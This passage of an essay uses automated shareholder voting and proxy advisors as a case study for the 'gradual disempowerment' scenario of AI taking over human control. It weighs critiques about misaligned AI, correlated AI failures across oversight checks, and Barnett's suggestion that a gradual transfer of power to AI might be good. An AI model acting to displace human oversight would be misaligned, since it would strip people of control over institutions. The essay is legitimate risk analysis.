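Governments can investigate, regulate and sue proxy advisors, which are firms. An AI system isn't a legal person, but the firms that sell and use it are. JPMorgan, for example, remains responsible for a vote that Proxy IQ helped to prepare. This legal difference between proxy advisors and AI systems is therefore small as long as a company is responsible for each system.

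Legal responsibility may not constrain votes much, though. The Mercatus Center's *Reforming Index Fund Voting* argues that the only major constraint on how index funds vote is a duty to act in their investors' best interests, and that this duty is too vague to rule much out. Index funds routinely vote opposite ways on the most disputed questions. Both votes could be right if the funds' investors wanted different things, but few managers have asked them. An AI that voted either way could probably meet the same standard.

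Griffin (2022) told a Senate committee that fund managers hold votes without bearing the gains and losses, while their investors are "essentially powerless". In this account, the investors' power has passed to the managers. Tom Davidson makes a similar point about AI in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He accepts that states may care less about citizens whose work has no economic value, and that power could pass to a few capital owners, executives and officials. But he finds little argument that those few would lose power too, unless the AI were misaligned, meaning it pursued goals its developers didn't intend.

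The voting cases mostly support Davidson. When savers lacked influence, fund managers, ISS's policy staff, company boards or politicians had it instead. The Dell ballot comes closest to an exception. A software routine produced a vote that nobody at T. Rowe wanted and nobody outside the firm had arranged, though the buyers benefited from it.

One could reply that people at the top can become figureheads too. Britain's tax authority still collects revenue in the king's name, but he doesn't set the rates or decide how to spend the money. An AI that served a company as an institution might leave its chief executive in the same position. But the monarchy is a poor example of power slipping away unnoticed, because one king was beheaded and another fled before Parliament secured its supremacy.

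### Votes are one check among several

Shareholders' votes mainly decide who sits on the board. Shareholders don't set prices, hire staff or choose which factories to build, and even in choosing directors they often depend on somebody else to spot the problem. According to Harvard Magazine's *Index funds defer to corporate management* (2020), the law professor Lucian Bebchuk found that the three largest index managers pay little attention to poor performance at most companies unless an activist hedge fund is demanding change.

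The voting cases provide only limited evidence about AI. If automatic voting did little visible harm, that may be because hedge funds, lenders, customers and employees were still watching companies. AI agents could eventually take over much of these groups' work too, by trading shares, choosing suppliers and running companies.

Suppose four checks each miss 30 percent of badly run companies. If their mistakes are independent, fewer than 1 percent of those companies escape all four (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.0081). If one AI model runs all four and makes the same mistakes in each, 30 percent escape. Real checks already share some mistakes, and different AI models would share only some, so the actual change would be smaller. It would still be much larger than any change that was possible when software automated only the votes.

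Competition should reduce the danger. An investor whose AI detects a problem that other investors' models have missed can bet against the company and make money, which gives investors a reason to use models that assess companies differently. But this works only for mistakes that eventually lower the share price. It offers little protection against a company that profits by harming people who can't make it pay for the damage.

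The loss of other checks would also make a vote matter more to its owner. If a manager votes the nurse's shares badly today, she still has her salary, and the hospital still needs her. If AI did her job, those shares might become her main source of income, and their votes one of her few ways to influence a company. The voting cases come from a period when savers had little to lose by delegating, so they probably understate the stakes.

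### What would owners have done otherwise?

Few shareholders ever read the filings and thought about them, so an automatic vote rarely replaces a careful owner's decision. *The Shareholder Democracy Lie* (2025) calls shareholder democracy a myth that has helped to legitimize undemocratic corporate power. Professional managers may also put less thought into their votes than it appears, and may vote for show. *Stewardship Theater* (2022) argues that the largest managers probably see voting as a way to reduce political pressure on themselves. The article infers that motive from their circumstances and history, so it is more a plausible suspicion than a finding.

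*Mirror Voting* provides the best numbers on how much the judgment of index managers has mattered. It covers more than 600,000 ballot items from 2005 through 2025. If index funds had mirrored the other shareholders' votes, 12 results would have changed, or about one in 50,000. If they had followed the recommendations of proxy advisors or management, thousands would have changed.

So the managers' own judgment almost never changed the result the other shareholders would have reached. On this evidence, the danger in automating the managers' votes comes more from what replaces that judgment than from losing it. A rule that copies the votes of many other owners leaves the outcome to those owners, but managers who all follow the same recommendation can outvote them.

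The 12 changed results tended to be contentious votes, so they may matter more than 12 typical votes would. Recounting old ballots also can't detect influence from before the vote, such as a board dropping a pay plan because it expected BlackRock to object. And the quality of mirrored votes depends on the votes being copied. If the other shareholders had all let similar AI models vote for them, index funds that mirrored them would add weight to the models' votes.

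The right comparison also depends on the manager. A firm with no voting staff might otherwise use a benchmark, side with management or leave the ballot blank. An AI tool that reads the filings could easily be an improvement there. At a firm with thirty specialists, the same tool could replace real oversight. A study that averaged results across both kinds of firm might find that AI had no effect.

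Comparing AI only with past practice would also leave out better ways to involve owners. In *How to Implement Shareholder Democracy*, Hart, Landemore and Zingales (2026) argue that the voting power of index funds lacks legitimacy with both the funds' investors and the wider public, and that pass-through voting alone can't fix this. They propose an assembly of randomly chosen investors or beneficiaries, modeled on the citizens' assemblies that some governments have used. The assembly would decide or recommend how the fund votes on environmental, social and other questions.

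An assembly addresses owners' inattention by giving each member a larger say. In a fund with a million equal investors, each has a millionth of the say, whereas each member of an assembly of 100 has a hundredth of the say over all the fund's votes and so has a much better reason to read the material. Landemore also worked with Fulay and colleagues on AI representatives, which take almost the opposite approach by predicting what every investor would want without asking any of them to study the question. A fund could combine the two by having an assembly review a sample of the representatives' votes.

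### Can people take control back?

Jedlička mainly objects that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse. In the scenarios as he reads them, people just watch as AI takes over, although new technology has repeatedly provoked organized resistance. His examples range from the Luddites, English textile workers who broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, to American screenwriters bargaining for limits on AI. He also objects that the scenarios assume a fairly uniform rollout, when the United States, the European Union and China have very different institutions. According to Jedlička, Kulveit and his co-authors expect AI-equipped security forces to contain a revolt. The voting cases cannot test that expectation.

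The retreat from proxy advisors in 2025 and 2026 looks much like the resistance Jedlička has in mind, and it showed that a practice that had seemed entrenched could be reversed. Two large financial firms brought voting decisions in-house, Glass Lewis announced the end of its benchmark, and the US federal government turned against both Glass Lewis and ISS. The change was uneven across countries, since JPMorgan stopped using proxy advisors' research for US meetings only.

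But the reversal took more than three decades, and managers and politicians drove it with little involvement from savers. Only about 2 percent of eligible Vanguard investors chose a voting policy. In Semafor's *Shareholder democracy enters its Disney-princess-BuzzFeed-quiz era*, the head of Iconik, a startup that uses a quiz to match investors to voting profiles, calls it an uphill battle to get shareholders to open the email, understand it and decide. JPMorgan also gave AI some of the work it took back from the advisors.

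JPMorgan could stop using proxy advisers because it already had its own guidelines and specialists. A small manager that followed an adviser's benchmark policy had neither, and could realistically only switch to another adviser. This supports the claim that people who delegate for long enough lose the ability to stop, but it doesn't prove it, because many of these managers never had the staff to vote on their own.

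Jedlička concedes that events could follow the gradual path for a long time before unrest interrupts them. He also warns that past societies' success in correcting course doesn't guarantee the same with AI. His critique is a good reason to doubt that people would lose power smoothly, but a weaker reason to expect them to regain it, because they might object only after the specialists they would need had gone.

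### Would obedient AI be enough?

Some critics think the problem largely disappears if each AI reliably does what its user wants. An owner could ask her AI whether she was losing influence and what to do about it. Duvenaud, another of the paper's co-authors, accepts the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's version of this point, which is that AI agents aligned with one person or organization would at some point start working on the problem themselves.

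One good reply in the online discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment* is that people's wishes can be unwise or contradictory. An AI can fully obey someone's wish not to think about a subject and still leave that person worse off. Many shareholders don't want to read ballots, and an obedient system would let them continue to ignore them. Even T. Rowe's software was following the firm's standing rule when it voted for the Dell buyout.

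It also matters whose wishes the AI serves. The nurse doesn't choose the system that votes her shares. If it is well aligned with her fund's manager, and the manager wants to avoid trouble with company boards, it will help the manager do that.

Another argument in the same discussion is that people who ignore good AI advice would reduce human control over the future once, but not end it. If just 1 percent of people listened, human control might shrink a hundredfold, but those people's preferences would still have influence. In shareholder voting, attentive owners keep their influence only if the default for everyone else's shares doesn't outvote them. Suppose the owners of 90 shares out of 100 stop paying attention, and the other ten shares split six to four in favor of a proposal. If the 90 mirror the ten, the proposal passes, and the attentive owners have decided the outcome. If the 90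 follow a benchmark and vote against, the proposal fails by 94 to 6.

Matthew Barnett, replying to Kulveit on the Effective Altruism Forum, asked whether a gradual and peaceful loss of human power might be good. He gave the example of the aristocracy, which lost influence because of the Industrial Revolution, a change most people don't regard as bad. One difference is that the aristocrats' power went to other people, who benefited from having it. Whether a transfer to AI could be good in the same way depends on whether AI systems have interests that count, and shareholder voting offers no evidence about that.

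Barnett's point does apply to owners who care only about money. An index fund investor with no say in any vote still earns the market's return, and many people would happily accept that arrangement. But the return depends partly on someone else holding the companies' managers to account, so the arrangement looks worse if every investor accepts it.
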